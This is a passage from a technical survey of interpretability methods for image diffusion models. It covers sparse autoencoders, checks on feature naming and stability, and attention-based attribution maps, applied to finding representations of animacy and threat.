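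Huang and colleagues kept one dictionary for each layer and gave it the denoising step *t* as an extra input. Their method, TIDE, adjusts the activation *x* before encoding it:

*x*′ = *x*(1 + scale(*t*)) + shift(*t*)

A small network computes the scale and shift from values that the transformer already uses to adapt its layers to each step. On new pictures, this reduced the squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102 and raised cosine similarity from 0.962 to 0.964. The gain was small, and most of the improvement in cosine similarity came from sampling the positions. The squared error on new pictures was still about four times the error on the training pictures, so the SAEs had overfitted their 80,000 training examples.

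TIDE's figures aren't comparable with those for SDXL Turbo. Its default dictionary has 73,728 features and keeps 5% of them active, about 3,700 at every position, while Surkov and colleagues used at most 160 active features for SDXL Turbo. An SAE that can combine thousands of directions should reconstruct almost anything well, but a list of thousands of active features is too long for anyone to read. Huang and colleagues also took TIDE's activations from photographs with added noise rather than from images being generated.

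### Separating new content from old

Another weakness of a dictionary shared across steps is that most of its features describe content already present at the previous step, because much of each activation carries over. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) measured this carryover in the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. They recorded six activations at each position, about ten steps apart. A linear prediction from the previous recording alone explained 67% of the variance in the next one.

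ReSAE subtracts this prediction from the actual activation, leaving a residual. For example, suppose each activation is a single number and the formula multiplies the previous one by 0.9. If the previous activation is 10, the prediction is 9, and if the actual activation is 12, the residual is 3. For each position, the SAE's input is the first activation followed by the five residuals, and a single set of about 50 active features describes the whole sequence. Something that enters the picture at step 20 and stays there appears in only one of the residuals, so one feature can record both what entered and when.

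To test this, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the step from the change in feature strengths. Chance was 25%:

| SAE trained on | Follows a feature across steps | Switch located | Variance explained, whole activation | Variance explained, new content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
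| Residuals, all steps together (ReSAE) | yes | 45% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Raw activations, all steps together | yes | 31% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Raw activations, one shared dictionary | yes | 35% | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Residuals, separate SAE for each step | no | 63% | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Separate SAEs were best at locating a switch of image category because each of their features belongs to one step, so knowing which features changed is almost enough to locate the switch. ReSAE did best among the methods that can follow a feature over time. On DiT, using only the five most informative features, it located the switch 62% of the time, compared with 54% for an SAE modelled on TIDE and 33% by chance.

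ReSAE's advantage depends on the settings. With a dictionary four times larger, its lead over raw activations shrank from 13 percentage points to 2, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. On DiT, the lead with five features disappeared once Yeung and colleagues removed the overall size of the change from the data. Five features were enough to detect that something had changed, but a classifier using them to identify the kind of edit, such as a change of colour or pose, had an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance.

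An ordinary SAE trained at step 25 is the simplest way to find out whether an activation at that step contains information about danger. ReSAE is for finding out when that information first appears.

### Checks before interpreting any feature

The researcher should first measure explained variance on new prompts, separately for each block and step. The researcher also needs a second check, because the first Flux SAEs explained more than 60% of the variance even though almost all of their features were dead.

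The number of dead features depends on how long a feature must be inactive before it is counted as dead. During training, Surkov and colleagues used a threshold of 10 million examples, and Yeung and colleagues used 2,000. A useful feature that responds to one example in 10,000 would be inactive for 2,000 examples in a row about 80% of the time. It is better to count dead features after training, on several million new activations, and to report how many features are rarely active.

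The third check is to put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model and generate pictures from the same prompts and starting noise. An SAE will pass this easily if its block does little. The LPIPS of 0.163 for mid.0 is weak evidence about its SAE's quality, because removing the block has only a subtle effect. The researcher should therefore also measure the change when the block's output is removed. Explained variance can't replace this check, because the SAE for down.2.1 had the highest explained variance of the four and still changed the pictures most.

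Huang and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID means a closer match. PixArt-α scored 7.30 on its own, 7.93 with a plain SAE's reconstructions and 7.45 with TIDE's. The FID varied more with the block where they inserted the reconstruction than with the type of SAE. With TIDE, it was 10.49 at block 4, 8.92 at block 10, 7.64 at block 27 and 7.34 at the last block, 28. A plain SAE scored 7.34 at block 27, better than TIDE's 7.64.

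Huang and colleagues conclude that deep layers are the best place for an SAE, because they hold richer content and replacing their activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises FID less. But FID may be lower there only because fewer blocks remain to amplify the error. An error at block 4 passes through 24 more blocks, while an error at block 28 passes through none. Coarse properties such as animacy tend to be easiest to read from the middle blocks, so a researcher studying them may have to accept a higher FID.

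Reconstructions can also make pictures follow their prompts less closely while barely changing their realism, as measured by FID. On FLUX.1 dev, TIDE's reconstructions raised the FID only from 10.09 to 10.13, but a score for whether objects had the colours given in the prompt fell from 0.612 to 0.549. With a plain SAE, that score fell to 0.489. A study of threat should therefore check whether the model still produces snakes and guns when prompted for them.

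### How a good reconstruction loses a property

The SAE in the worked example dropped the fangs because they were faint. Leaving them out added 0.6% to the error, and using the two allowed features for scales and gravel reduced the error more. ReSAE measured a similar loss in its comparison SAE, which was trained on raw activations. At the last of six recorded steps, that SAE explained 57% of the variance in the activation but only 3% of the variance in what was new since the previous recorded step. The 57% figure alone does not show that the SAE missed nearly everything the model had just added.

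An SAE may not learn a feature for a rare property, even one that is strong in the activations where it appears. Suppose fangs appear in one activation out of 10,000 and account for 5% of the variance there. Across the whole training set, they account for about 0.0005% of the variance. An SAE that explains 80% of the variance leaves 20% unexplained, which is 40,000 times as much, so training will make almost any other improvement to the dictionary before it adds a feature for fangs.

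Which concepts are rare depends on the training prompts. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the first ten and last ten features of down.2.1, which amount to a random sample because the numbering is arbitrary. The descriptions include luxury kitchens, brooches, cushions, sneakers and yarn, but no animals or weapons. Twenty of 5,120 features is a small sample, but it is consistent with training captions that include many about shopping. A researcher who wants features for predators or violence can add prompts about them to the training data.

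Linear probes can show whether the SAE has lost information about a property, such as threat. The researcher fits one probe to the original activations and another to the SAE's feature strengths, using the same labels and held-out categories. If the first probe has an AUROC of 0.9 and the second only 0.6, the activations contained the information and the SAE probably discarded most of it. Searching the SAE's features for one that represents threat would then be pointless, because a single feature is a linear probe with one non-zero weight.

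## Finding the features that carry a property

A trained SAE gives the researcher thousands of unnamed features. To find the ones for "animate" or "threatening", the researcher can look at the pictures that activate each feature most strongly and name it from those, or can collect labelled pictures and search for features that distinguish pictures with the property from pictures without it.

### Naming features from their strongest images

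To name a feature, researchers usually run the generator on thousands of prompts, pick out the pictures in which the feature was strongest, and describe what they have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but for more than that researchers use a vision-language model, as Surkov and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the output of CLIP's image encoder and named each feature with the word whose text embedding was closest to the feature's direction. This works because CLIP's text and image embeddings share a space. Directions inside a denoiser can't be compared with words in this way.

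In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find features by comparing words with pictures. They trained SAEs with 18,432 features on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step. For each feature, they took the 64 of 10,000 pictures with the highest activations and cut out a patch around the position in each where the feature was most active. They embedded the patches with SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, and averaged the embeddings, giving more weight to stronger activations. A query such as "rose" retrieves the feature whose average is closest to the query's text embedding.

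A query such as "red dress" may retrieve a feature for dresses of any colour. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues also search with the embedding of "red dress" minus that of "dress", a method they call contrastive retrieval. A researcher looking for features that represent threat could try "a snake about to strike" minus "a snake".

The search excludes any feature that is active in fewer than 64 of the 10,000 pictures. Across 30 dictionaries, 41.3% of features met this threshold. If sharks appeared in 50 of the pictures, the search would miss a feature that was active only for sharks.

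### Testing a name

A feature's strongest activations can suggest too narrow a label. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 pictures. The strongest 64 are all of snakes, and the other 936 are 200 of snakes and 736 of ropes, hoses and winding roads. The label "snake", chosen from the top 64, would fit only 264 of the 1,000 pictures (26%), so "long curved thing" would be better. D-Scope's averages have the same weakness because they also come from the strongest activations.

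A name is a prediction about which pictures will activate the feature, so the researcher can test it:

1. Sort the activating pictures into bands from weakest to strongest, and draw some from each band.
2. Add pictures in which the feature is inactive. Choose some at random and others because they fit the name or nearly fit it.
3. Shuffle the pictures and show them, with the name, to a person or a vision-language model who has not seen the activations. Ask which pictures activate the feature.

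Pictures of ropes in the weak activation bands would show that the label "snake" is wrong. Pictures of snakes that don't activate the feature would show that it covers only some snakes, perhaps those with visible scales. The near misses matter because most random pictures show things like kitchens and cars, which are easy to tell from snakes. When reporting overall accuracy, the researcher should weight each band by the number of pictures it contains.

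### Naming features by what they draw

Changing a feature's strength and seeing how the picture changes can also help show what the feature means. This is easy to do in Kandinsky 2.2, where the denoiser works from a single CLIP image embedding. In one informal case study, researchers trained an SAE with 81,920 features on 5 million such embeddings. They made an icon for each feature by generating a picture from an embedding that contained it. Reducing a fog feature thinned the fog, and reducing the features for an animal shrank the animal until it disappeared. The method also worked on the generator Stable Cascade.

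A single picture activated hundreds of features, including several cat features that differed in small details. Editing them one at a time was awkward, so the researchers clustered features with similar directions and edited each cluster as a unit. SAEs with fewer active features had more generic features for each subject, but reconstructed the embeddings less accurately.

The case study relies on example pictures and gives no success rates. One reader pointed out that the generated pictures showed a big cat described as a tiger to be a leopard, because it came out spotted or solid black and never striped.

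Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, automated this kind of naming. They trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the features that responded to nouns, adjectives and adverbs in captions, about 10% of the total. They then generated pictures with and without each feature added, and a vision-language model picked the keywords that best described the difference. The names included "bird", "desert", "neon" and "elderly".

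To check the features' names, Olson and colleagues compared the changed pictures with the original prompt and with the same prompt plus the feature's name. The average CLIP similarity was 0.216 for the original prompt and 0.228 for the longer one. The gain was statistically significant over 100 pairs, but it was small compared with the fall in similarity to the original prompt, from 0.264 to 0.216. The gain isn't clearly due to the feature, because they didn't report the similarity for a wrong name, or for the unchanged picture and the longer prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, many features had no clear meaning and steering was much harder.

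Xu and colleagues tested retrieved features more systematically, with 1,000 edits such as turning a green dress red. They added one feature's direction inside the object's outline and measured how much closer the object moved to the query, according to SigLIP 2. For comparison, they also made the edits with a dense direction, the difference between the activations for the original picture and those for a picture generated from the edited prompt. The gains in this table are averages over 15 dictionaries, in thousandths of a unit of cosine similarity:

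| Generator | Direct retrieval | Contrastive retrieval | Dense direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| SANA, the multi-step parent of SANA-Sprint | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

A single feature found from a few words gave 69% to 82% of the gain from the dense direction, which requires a finished example of the edit. But for every picture, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and kept the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score. Choosing the best of ten would give even a random direction some gain, and the benchmark doesn't include random directions. They also used SigLIP 2 to choose the features, so the test favours features that match how SigLIP 2 represents a phrase such as "red dress".

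Colours and textures were easier to change than an object's state or shape, such as whether an umbrella is open. Threat may also be hard to change, because it often depends on state, as with a raised knife or a snake's open mouth.

### Ranking features against labels

A researcher with labelled pictures can rank features without naming them. Xu and colleagues searched SANA-Sprint's dictionary for a nudity feature using 77 human-labelled pictures, 35 with nudity and 42 without. For each feature, they scored every picture by averaging the feature's activations at its 16 strongest positions, then picked the feature with the highest AUROC. On 118 new pictures from different scenes, that feature had an AUROC of 0.980.

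The new pictures were essential because, with so many features to choose from, some can appear to predict the label by luck. If none of the 18,432 features contained any information about the label, each one's AUROC on only 77 pictures would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the best would reach about 0.77 if the features were independent. As with a linear probe, the researcher has to hold out whole categories.

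### Why coarse properties are hard to find

Nudity has a fairly consistent appearance. Animate things include birds, beetles, sharks and people, and an SAE may have a separate feature for each. Suppose a "bird" feature is active in 10% of animate pictures and no inanimate ones. In 10% of comparisons between an animate and an inanimate picture, the animate one is a bird and scores higher. In the other 90% both score zero, which counts as half, so the AUROC is:

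0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

More generally, a feature that is either on or off has an AUROC of 0.5 + (*h* − *f*)/2, where *h* is the share of animate pictures that activate it and *f* is the share of inanimate ones. The last column of the table assumes equal numbers of each:

| | Active in animate pictures | Active in inanimate pictures | AUROC | Share of activating pictures that are animate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
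| "Bird" feature | 10% | 0% | 0.55 | 100% |
| "Fur texture" feature | 50% | 20% | 0.65 | 71% |
| Ten features like "bird", with no overlap | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |

The ten features together identify every animate picture, but each alone has an AUROC close to chance. The fur feature ranks above all of them, although it is also active for coats and plush toys. In a search with 77 pictures, thousands of useless features would score higher than the bird feature. A researcher who looked only at the top-ranked features could wrongly conclude that the SAE contains no information about animacy.

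A better method is a *k*-sparse probe, which selects *k* features and fits a linear probe to only those. With the ten features above, the AUROC is 0.5 + *k*/20, so it rises steadily from 0.55 to 1. If the SAE had one general animacy feature, the AUROC would be high at *k* = 1 and then barely change. Plotting the AUROC against *k* shows which case is closer to the truth.

The difference between probes on SAE features and probes on the original activations is clearer when some categories are left out of training. If an animal probe's training pictures contain no birds, the bird feature is never active, so a probe with a penalty on its weights gives that feature zero weight and scores birds the same as spoons. A probe on the original activations might still recognise birds if all animals share a direction. When a *k*-sparse probe fails on new categories and an ordinary probe succeeds, the SAE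 has probably split the general property into specific ones. A researcher can partly fix this by using the features' names to add the bird feature by hand, but the detector then relies on the researcher's knowledge that birds are animals.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the division of a general property among several specific features. It tends to increase with dictionary size, as a "bird" feature gives way to "duck", "owl" and "bird in flight". Each specific feature may still have a clear name, so splitting does little harm when the researcher is looking for ducks, but it does more when the researcher is looking for animals in general.

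In absorption, the SAE has a general feature, but it is inactive in some cases it should cover. Suppose one direction *p* stands for "animal" and a perpendicular direction *q* stands for whatever distinguishes snakes from other animals. Both have length 1, and a picture of a snake has the activation *p* + *q*. An SAE with separate features for *p* and *q* needs both, each with a strength of 1. Another SAE could have a snake feature with the direction (*p* + *q*)/√2 and give it a strength of √2. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses one feature instead of two, with a total strength of about 1.41 instead of 2. The second SAE therefore has a lower L1 penalty, and under TopK it leaves room for another feature.

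The encoder for the "animal" feature can keep it off in snake pictures by using the direction *p* − *q*, which gives 1 for an animal that isn't a snake and 0 for a snake. The feature then effectively detects "animal, unless it's a snake". Absorption like this can be partial. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove in *A is for Absorption* that when a specific feature occurs only together with a general one, more absorption always means a smaller sparsity penalty, with no loss in reconstruction.

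The pictures that activate the feature most strongly would show dogs, horses and birds, so the name "animal" would seem correct. The gap appears only in pictures of animals that don't activate the feature, so any test of a feature's name should include such pictures. Absorption could be a particular problem when looking for features that represent threat, because a general "danger" feature might be inactive for the most common dangers, such as guns, if they have features of their own.

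Researchers measure both splitting and absorption in language models with the task of recognising a word's first letter. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), the usual test for splitting adds features to a *k*-sparse probe and checks whether F1 rises by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of activating examples that have the property with the share of examples with the property that activate the feature, and is 1 when both shares are 100%. The test requires an F1 of 0.4 to count a feature as representing a letter, whereas a bird feature used to detect animacy has an F1 of 0.18. The test for absorption fits an ordinary linear probe as a reference and counts cases in which the SAE's main features for a letter fail to detect it.

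The absorption test should also work on images. The researcher fits an animacy probe to the original activations and finds the pictures that the probe correctly classifies as animate but in which the "animal" features are inactive. The researcher then checks which features are active instead. If most of these pictures show snakes and the snake feature's direction overlaps with the probe's, absorption is the likely cause.

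In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why starting from features and starting from labels can give different answers. They treat both a concept and a feature as a set of inputs. A feature that is active for every tiger and every car will appear in any list of features that cover tigers, but "tiger" is not an adequate name for it. They also prove that a single feature of an SAE with an L1 penalty can separate a concept exactly when a flat boundary can, which is the same condition a linear probe needs. So if a probe perfectly separates pictures of animate things from other pictures, a single feature could too, but training may not produce that feature. In a TopK SAE, stronger features might also keep an "animal" feature from activating in cluttered pictures.

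### Category features in a vision encoder

Olson and colleagues looked for general features in DINOv2, the predecessor of the vision encoder DINOv3. They used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which belong to a hierarchy where, for example, Pembroke corgis are corgis and corgis are dogs. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing all the classes that activate it, then computed the share of classes in that category that activate the feature. They call this share ontological coverage.

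If a hierarchy had 60 kinds of bird among 400 kinds of animal, a feature active for exactly the birds would have a coverage of 1. If it were also active for one kind of spider, the smallest category containing all its classes would be "animal", and coverage would fall to 61/400, or 0.15. A single stray class can therefore give a good feature a low score. A feature active for only one class automatically has a coverage of 1, so high coverage is informative only for features active for several classes.

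SAEs trained on all 40 layers had 491,520 features in total, of which 479 had a coverage above 0.99. Six of 491,520 random directions and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 activation entries exceeded that threshold. In layer 36, 90 features perfectly covered multi-class categories such as whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

SAEs can therefore learn features for whole categories, although only about one in a thousand features met this standard. The examples Olson and colleagues name are much narrower than "animal" or "object", which fits the idea that animacy is spread over many features. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because they tend to respond to a mixture of unrelated classes.

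### SAE features against plain probes

SAE features can't add information to an activation, but they might make a property easier to find, especially when there are few labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on many classification tasks with language models. According to Saurez and colleagues' summary, SAE features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines.

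Olson and colleagues made a similar comparison with image encoders. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either the encoder's output or an SAE's features, and tested them on four other image sets, including sketches and artworks. The SAE improved accuracy in five of twelve comparisons and reduced it in seven, although they describe its results as better than the baselines. With DINOv2, the SAE raised accuracy on sketches from 62.2% to 63.4% but lowered it on artworks and cartoons from 75.2% to 66.3%. The drop matters more to a researcher who wants a detector that works across styles.

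Neither comparison involves an image generator. Xu and colleagues' nudity feature comes from one, but they didn't fit an ordinary probe to the same 77 pictures, so its AUROC of 0.980 doesn't show that the SAE helped. Researchers who report an SAE feature for animacy or threat should also report an ordinary probe's score.

### Random networks and random features

A readable name is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on language models with random weights to SAEs trained on fully trained models. Automatic scores for how well a description predicts a feature's activations were similar for both. This may be because the input already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve. Similarly, if the latent image in an image generator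 already contains a snake's scales, a denoiser with random weights might preserve enough of the pattern for an SAE to learn a scales feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. They fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These crippled SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

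| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In a test on artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. These results mean that a high interpretability score isn't enough to tell whether a "predator" feature is real. They don't prove that SAE features are meaningless, since the standard measures may be too easy.

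### Agreement between training seeds

A simpler check is to train the SAE again from a different random seed, which changes the initial weights, and see whether the same feature appears. Features come out in a different order each time, so the researcher first has to match them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes the usual method, which pairs the features of two SAEs one to one so that their directions are as similar as possible overall. In the strictest version, a feature counts as shared only if it has the same partner whether features are matched by encoder or by decoder, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both cases.

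Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that many features in one SAE have no match in another trained on the same data. Smaller models and smaller SAEs had a higher proportion of shared features. The unmatched features were often quite interpretable, so a single training run misses some features that another would find. For example, a second SAE might have a feature for weapons even if the first does not.

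In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), longer training did not remove the disagreement between seeds. Features generally became more stable in deeper layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2, though some Pythia models did not follow this pattern. Agreement between seeds also clearly distinguished a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights, which had been difficult to do with interpretability scores. Reappearing across seeds is therefore better evidence for a feature than having a plausible label.

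The seeds have to be independent. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), an earlier design called the archetypal SAE seemed stable only because its runs began from the same initial values. The paper proposes a different training method, which made dictionaries for Gemma 2 agree more closely throughout training.

These random-network and seed results come from language models, and apparently nobody has repeated them on an image generator. D-Scope includes 150 SAEs, but Xu and colleagues trained each with only one seed and used only trained generators. Until someone runs these tests on image generators, a researcher who finds an animacy feature should train at least two more SAEs and check whether it appears in them too.

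Matching single features may be too strict a test for a coarse property. One SAE might divide animals by species and another by body part, so few of their features would match even though both cover all animals. The researcher can instead fit a *k*-sparse probe to each SAE and check whether the probes give similar scores to the same new pictures.

### Using SAEs to discover properties

Researchers who find SAEs useful reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes between tasks that start with a known concept and tasks that aim to find one. It accepts that SAEs may be less effective for the first kind, and argues that the negative results come from that kind and many of the successes from the second. Its suggested uses include finding unknown sources of bias in a model and spurious correlations in an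 existing predictor.

This defence is fair, but the random-network results also apply to discovery, because many of the plausibly named features in a dictionary may reflect only the input or the SAE. A newly discovered property still needs to be tested on pictures labelled for that property.

Animacy and threat are known properties, so a linear probe is the better first choice for reading them. An SAE can then help show what the probe has learned. The researcher lists the features whose strengths most closely track the probe's score across many pictures. If the list for a threat probe includes "tall grass" and "open mouth" along with "snake" and "gun", the next test set should include harmless pictures of tall grass and open mouths, such as rabbits in tall grass and people yawning.

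## Tracing a property to words and image regions

A linear probe might give a picture of "a snake on a path" a high score for threat. The score alone doesn't show whether it came from the snake, the tall grass beside it or the word "snake" in the prompt. Attribution methods divide a score among the words or image regions that produced it. Attention maps are the quickest to make, because the denoiser computes them anyway. Integrated gradients take more computation, but researchers can apply them to any score, including a probe's.

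### Combining attention maps

Each cross-attention head in a U-Net computes:

*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*)

output = *AV*

Each row of *Q* is the query of one image position and has *d* entries. Each row of *K* is the key of one word, and the matching row of *V* is that word's value, which is the content the word contributes. The softmax makes each position's weights over the words add up to 1, and the head uses those weights to average the values. A word's attention map consists of its weights at all the image positions.

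Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 of these heads, and each produces a new map at every denoising step. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced DAAM, a method that combines these maps into one per word by enlarging them to the size of the picture and adding them up over heads, layers and steps. To get an outline, it keeps the pixels whose total is at least a set fraction of the map's highest value.

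*What the DAAM: Interpreting Stable Diffusion Using Cross Attention* tested DAAM on 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped around. It compared DAAM's attention maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, using intersection over union (IoU). With a cut-off of 0.4 on the maps, the average IoU was 60.7% for the ordinary captions and 58.3% for the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture scored about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects from a description, scored about 71%. A noun's attention therefore tends to fall on the object it names.

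People also rated the maps for 2,800 words of all kinds. Tang and colleagues dropped any word that a rater found too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good" on a five-point scale, and those for numerals and adverbs were nearer to "fair". These ratings show that the maps look sensible but not that they are right, because no rater knows which pixels a word like "quickly" affected.

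A map is easier to interpret next to the maps of other words. The cut-off is relative to each map's maximum, so even a comma gets a highlighted area. Maps for unrelated pairs of words overlapped with an average IoU of 47.5%, so part of any word's map probably has little to do with that word. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, deal with this by subtracting one word's map from another's. For "a red apple on a wooden table", subtracting the "table" map from the "apple" map makes the apple stand out from its surroundings.

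Xiao and Legrady also kept the maps from each step separate. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, attention was spread widely and moved around in the early steps, then settled. Separate maps are therefore better for finding when an object's position became stable, which DAAM's total doesn't show. The total is still better for locating the object, since Tang and colleagues found that leaving out steps or layers made the outlines worse.

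### Why weight isn't influence

Suppose that at one image position, "path" has a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "snake" has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1. "Path" contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the output, and "snake" contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, nearly three times as much. An attention map would make "path" look more important because it shows only the weights.

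Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects this error. The result still doesn't measure influence, because later layers may amplify one contribution and leave another unused. The text encoder also mixes information between words, so attention to "path" may bring in information about the snake.

In one experiment, Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while making the model reuse the original attention maps. The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. Since the attention maps were fixed, the new adjective must have acted through its value vectors.

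Maps are also least reliable when two words name similar things. For prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", the two nouns' maps overlapped with an average IoU of 46.7%, compared with 22.9% for dissimilar nouns. When the overlap was high, the model drew both objects in at most 36% of pictures, compared with at least 72% when it was low. If a picture of "a snake and a lizard" shows only one animal, it might be impossible to tell from the maps which word produced it.

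The same problem affects language models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) warn that attention scores don't directly measure the causal influence of input words and can mislead when used as attributions.

### Choosing the heads

DAAM weights every head equally, although some heads may respond mainly to colours or backgrounds. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) kept only the heads most relevant to animals. To rank the heads, they used 34 concepts, each with ten example words. While Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated random pictures, they compared each head's queries with one example word per concept and counted how often each concept got the most attention. They treated the heads with the highest counts for "Animals" as the most relevant.

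They then generated 100 pictures from prompts such as "photo of a monkey" and compared the maps with outlines from Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation program. The table gives the average IoU at three cut-offs:

| Heads used | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
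| 40 most relevant | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

The 30 most relevant heads clearly did better than the 30 least relevant, but the evidence that they improve on DAAM is weaker. At the best cut-off they scored about two percentage points higher than DAAM, and Park and colleagues chose the number 30 because it worked best on these same pictures. With 20 heads, the result was worse than DAAM at every cut-off. The least relevant heads also scored high, so a high score alone doesn't show that a head has a special connection to animals. When a picture contains one large animal, even heads without such a connection overlap with it considerably.

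Selecting heads may be more useful for words with two meanings. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both, while the "Animals" heads picked out only the animal and the "Electronics" heads only the device. This is a single example. It would be worth trying the same comparison on a cow-shaped mug to see whether the "Animals" heads respond to it.

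### ConceptAttention in diffusion transformers

In a U-Net, a researcher can compare any word with the image, even one that isn't in the prompt. This is harder in an MMDiT such as FLUX.1. The model updates the text vectors at every layer, so a word that isn't in the prompt has no vectors at the later layers, and adding it to the prompt would change the picture.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) solves this by processing extra concept words, chosen by the researcher, alongside the prompt. These might be "dragon", "sky" and "grass". At each layer, their vectors go through the same weights as the prompt's and take in information from the image and from each other. No information passes from them to the image or the prompt, so the picture is the same as it would be without them.

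Helbling and colleagues make the maps by comparing attention outputs instead of queries and keys. The output at an image position is an attention-weighted sum of values, and each concept also has an output. They take the dot product of each position's output with each concept's output, then apply a softmax over the concepts so that the scores at each position sum to one. Finally, they average the maps over layers.

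They tested this on FLUX.1 Schnell using real photographs with noise added, and found that a middling amount of noise worked best. ImageNet-Segmentation and the first PascalVOC test use photographs with one labelled class, and the last column covers photographs with several. Scores are average IoU in per cent:

| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
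|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Cross-attention weights | FLUX.1 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The comparison within FLUX.1 shows that attention outputs work better than attention weights. DINO's maps don't use any text, yet it scored only 1.6 points less than ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation by finding the main object. A good score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects the meaning of a word. It is harder to score well this way on the test with several classes, where ConceptAttention had its largest lead over DAAM.

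The softmax makes each map depend on the other concepts in the list. Suppose a spoon's position has a dot product of 2 with "animal" and 0 with "background". The softmax gives "animal" 88% of that position, although there is no animal. Adding "cutlery", with a dot product of 5, lowers the share for "animal" to 5%. The list therefore needs plausible alternatives, and the raw dot products are also worth checking.

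ConceptAttention also can't show what the model used to draw the picture, since the extra words don't affect the picture. Its maps are more like the output of a probe applied at each position, except that the probe's direction comes from a word instead of labelled examples.

### Properties that no word names

The prompt "a snake on a path" doesn't contain the words "animate" or "dangerous", so neither word has a map. Using the map for "snake" as a map of danger assumes that the snake is the source of the danger, but the source might be a cliff edge beside the path.

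Adding "dangerous" to the prompt changes the generated image, and maps for adjectives tend to spread beyond the nouns they describe. Tang and colleagues found that, on average, only 62% of an adjective's map lay inside its noun's map. The map for "dangerous" might therefore cover much of the grass as well as the snake.

A better option is to compare the image with a word that has no effect on it. In a U-Net, researchers can compute a key for "danger" and match it against the image's queries, as Park and colleagues did to score the heads. In an MMDiT, they can use ConceptAttention. But these studies tested their maps on visible objects such as dogs and monkeys, so there is little reason yet to trust a map for "danger".

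Every attribution map has a highest point, even when the picture lacks the property being traced. A map can suggest where a property is, but the researcher needs another method, such as a probe, to decide whether the picture has the property at all.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, start from a score instead of a word. The researcher chooses a score *f* that depends on the input *x*, and a baseline *x*′ that represents missing information. The attribution to entry *i* of the input is:

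IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*

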